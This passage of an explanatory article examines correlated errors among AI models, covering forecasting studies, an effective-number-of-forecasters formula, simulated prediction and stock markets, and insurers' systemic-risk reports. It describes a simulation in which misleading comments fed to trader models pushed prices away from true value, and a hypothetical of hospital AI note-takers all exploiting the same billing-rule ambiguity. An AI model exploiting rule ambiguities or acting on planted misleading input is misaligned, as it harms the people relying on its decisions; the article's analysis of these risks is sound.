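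The comparison included only two doctors and two models, too few to generalise to other dermatologists or dermatology software. The models also failed together mainly where the doctors failed. On photographs that both doctors judged correctly, the models failed together almost exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent. This suggests that much of the overlap in the models' errors came from lesions that are hard for anyone to judge from a photograph.

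### Forecasters and their chatbots

Shared errors could also spread from AI systems to the people who consult them. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability that each answer was yes, and subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast to get its error. The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. He concluded that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

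The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because all three errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people each flip their own coin to choose between a forecast of 40% and one of 60%. Their forecasts are independent, but both errors will be around −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so the errors will have a correlation of 0.96. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

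All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is stronger evidence of a common bias. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the models scored 0.16 to 0.18 and the community scored 0.08. Some of the models had probably seen answers during training, but removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the correlations.

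Spiro then tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict. They had moved slightly in that direction, but they had also moved towards the truth, as usually happens when more information comes out. After he allowed for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the community was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models, which was not statistically significant.

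This result can't rule out an influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Spiro's standard error implies that a reliable test would need about 1,300 questions, more than the roughly 500 he suggests. A bigger problem is that his second measurement came as early as February 2023, when none of the three models existed, so no forecaster could have consulted them. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site takes the median of their forecasts, which a few people copying a chatbot would barely change.

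The influence may also have run the other way, from people to models. Before ChatGPT's release, people's forecasts were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87), perhaps because the models learned from what people had written. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. But these figures come from five topics, and only 60 of the questions were from the later period, so they could easily be due to chance.

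### The effective number of forecasters

Like an ensemble of models, a group of forecasters gains less from averaging when its members make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of forecasters, meaning the number of independent forecasters whose average would be just as reliable:

**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

Here N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ² ÷ N. A correlation of ρ makes that variance (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) times as large, so the effective number of forecasters is N divided by that factor.

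Ten forecasters count as ten independent ones when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.679, they count as 10 ÷ 7.11, or about 1.4. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.5.

The figure of 0.679 comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability that it is. Some real markets now allow automated traders, and the researchers asked what would happen if all the traders were language models. They first measured error correlations in four small models, between copies of the same model and between different models.

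| Forecasters | Error correlation (ρ) | Effective number, for ten | Upper limit, for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral | 0.833 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Copies of GLM-4 | 0.682 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 | 0.614 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 | 0.588 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Different models | 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

So using models from different companies helps, but ten forecasters whose errors were as correlated as those models' errors would still be equivalent to little more than two independent forecasters. Some of the remaining correlation presumably reflects questions that are hard for every model.

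In the simulated market, each agent started with $100 and saw the current price before trading. It bought shares only if it was more confident in its answer than the price implied. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.2% of questions correctly on its own. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, so using more traders did not improve accuracy.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%.

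However, these correlations are between copies of one model, which differ only because language models choose their words partly at random. If a model's answers become less random, its copies will agree more. That agreement is bad for a market made up of copies, but it doesn't show that preference tuning makes two companies' products more alike. Comparing Tulu 3 with Meta's own chatbot version of Llama 3.1 would test claim B more directly, since different organisations made them from the same base model.

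Prompting ten copies of Llama to play different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also reduced the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, without reducing accuracy. That is nearly as low as the 0.40 from mixing Llama with Qwen. The result is more hopeful than those of the earlier prompting studies, but a model playing a domain expert gains no new knowledge of the field.

The setting is very different from a real prediction market. The agents answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with known answers, rather than forecasting events. Each question had one right option and one wrong one. Real traders can also look for news and learn from their losses. Begin and colleagues accept that a test built around misconceptions may inflate the correlations, because the models could have learned the same false beliefs from similar text.

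### A simulated stock market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which shared behaviour can move prices. The researchers first gave seven language models 64 trading situations that differed in factors such as recent price movements and analysts' views. Each model's trades partly reflected the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers removed that part and checked whether what was left was correlated between models.

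The models' leftover behaviour was correlated, and more strongly for models that scored higher on general tests of ability. However many such models trade, the variance of their average leftover behaviour cannot fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By the formula for the effective number, any number of these traders would count as at most about two independent ones.

Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues infer that using models from more companies would not deal with the main cause of joint failures. But the models came from four companies, and only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is far too few to show that the company doesn't matter. Models from one company can also have different base models, as Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 4 Scout do.

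The researchers then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. As copies of the model replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The copies' similarity did no harm here because they all reacted correctly to good information.

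Next, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets of only language models, the gap between the price and the true value grew to between five and seven times its size in markets of only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 68% for Gemini and 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the comments were neutral, all of the three models' trades pushed the price in the right direction.

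The experiment shows how easily the same bad information can mislead many traders at once, but it was a harsh test. Every comment pointed the same way, the traders had instructions to use the lower estimate, and they had no other source to check. The experiment also can't show what a shared base model contributed, because each market contained copies of only one language model, and the same comments misled all three models.

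Ross and colleagues did not simulate a market that mixed different companies' models. They base their claim about such markets on splitting the models' leftover behaviour into three parts: one shared within a model family, one shared by everyone in the market, and one unique to each trader. Suppose these account for 20%, 30% and 50% of the variance. Two traders from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Mixing families could raise the upper limit on the effective number from 2 to at most 3.3.

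The traders in this simulation behaved alike mostly because they started with identical portfolios. They ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and then acted similarly, whichever model they used. Real investors start with different holdings, so this source of correlation is largely a product of the simulation's design. Shared news is a more realistic source, and a bank that replaces its base model will still receive the same news as its rivals.

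### Insurers' scenarios and real incidents

Insurers have a financial reason to care about this, because they rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. Even a small correlation matters when there are many customers. If the losses on 1,000 equal policies had a pairwise correlation of 0.01, averaging would protect the insurer no more than it would with about 91 independent policies.

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. It distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). A shared base model could cause either problem. If its provider goes offline, every product that depends on it stops, and everybody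 notices. A blind spot in the model is harder to notice because the products keep running while they make the same mistake, perhaps for years.

The report sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic losses whose causes and size are almost impossible to determine in advance. Its evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that it does not estimate the probability of one either.

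The report's real-world example is the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to a cybersecurity program disabled about 8.5 million devices. Cueto notes that the outage was not directly related to AI. It shows that one supplier's mistake can stop unrelated organisations on the same day. Ross and colleagues give another precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms with similar rules helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion in share value. This happened long before anyone used foundation models for trading. In neither incident did a fault in one base model appear in several fields.

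Other accounts of such failures are hypothetical. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper warning that flaws in foundation models may cause losses across many industries and regions at once. Ross and colleagues imagine hospitals whose AI note-takers all exploit the same ambiguity in billing rules, while insurers' systems all reject the same legitimate claims. Both scenarios are plausible, and the experiments on inherited flaws show that a base model can pass on a weakness. But neither the scenarios nor the experiments measure how often this has happened outside a laboratory.

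To document a real case, an investigator would have to find the same fault in products from different fields, confirm that those products share a base model, and check whether similar products built on other base models have the fault too. Companies rarely publish enough information for this. Zurich recommends that organisations map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, which would at least help them find out which base models they rely on. Until more of them do, the first sign of a shared fault may be a run of similar complaints or insurance claims against seemingly unrelated companies.
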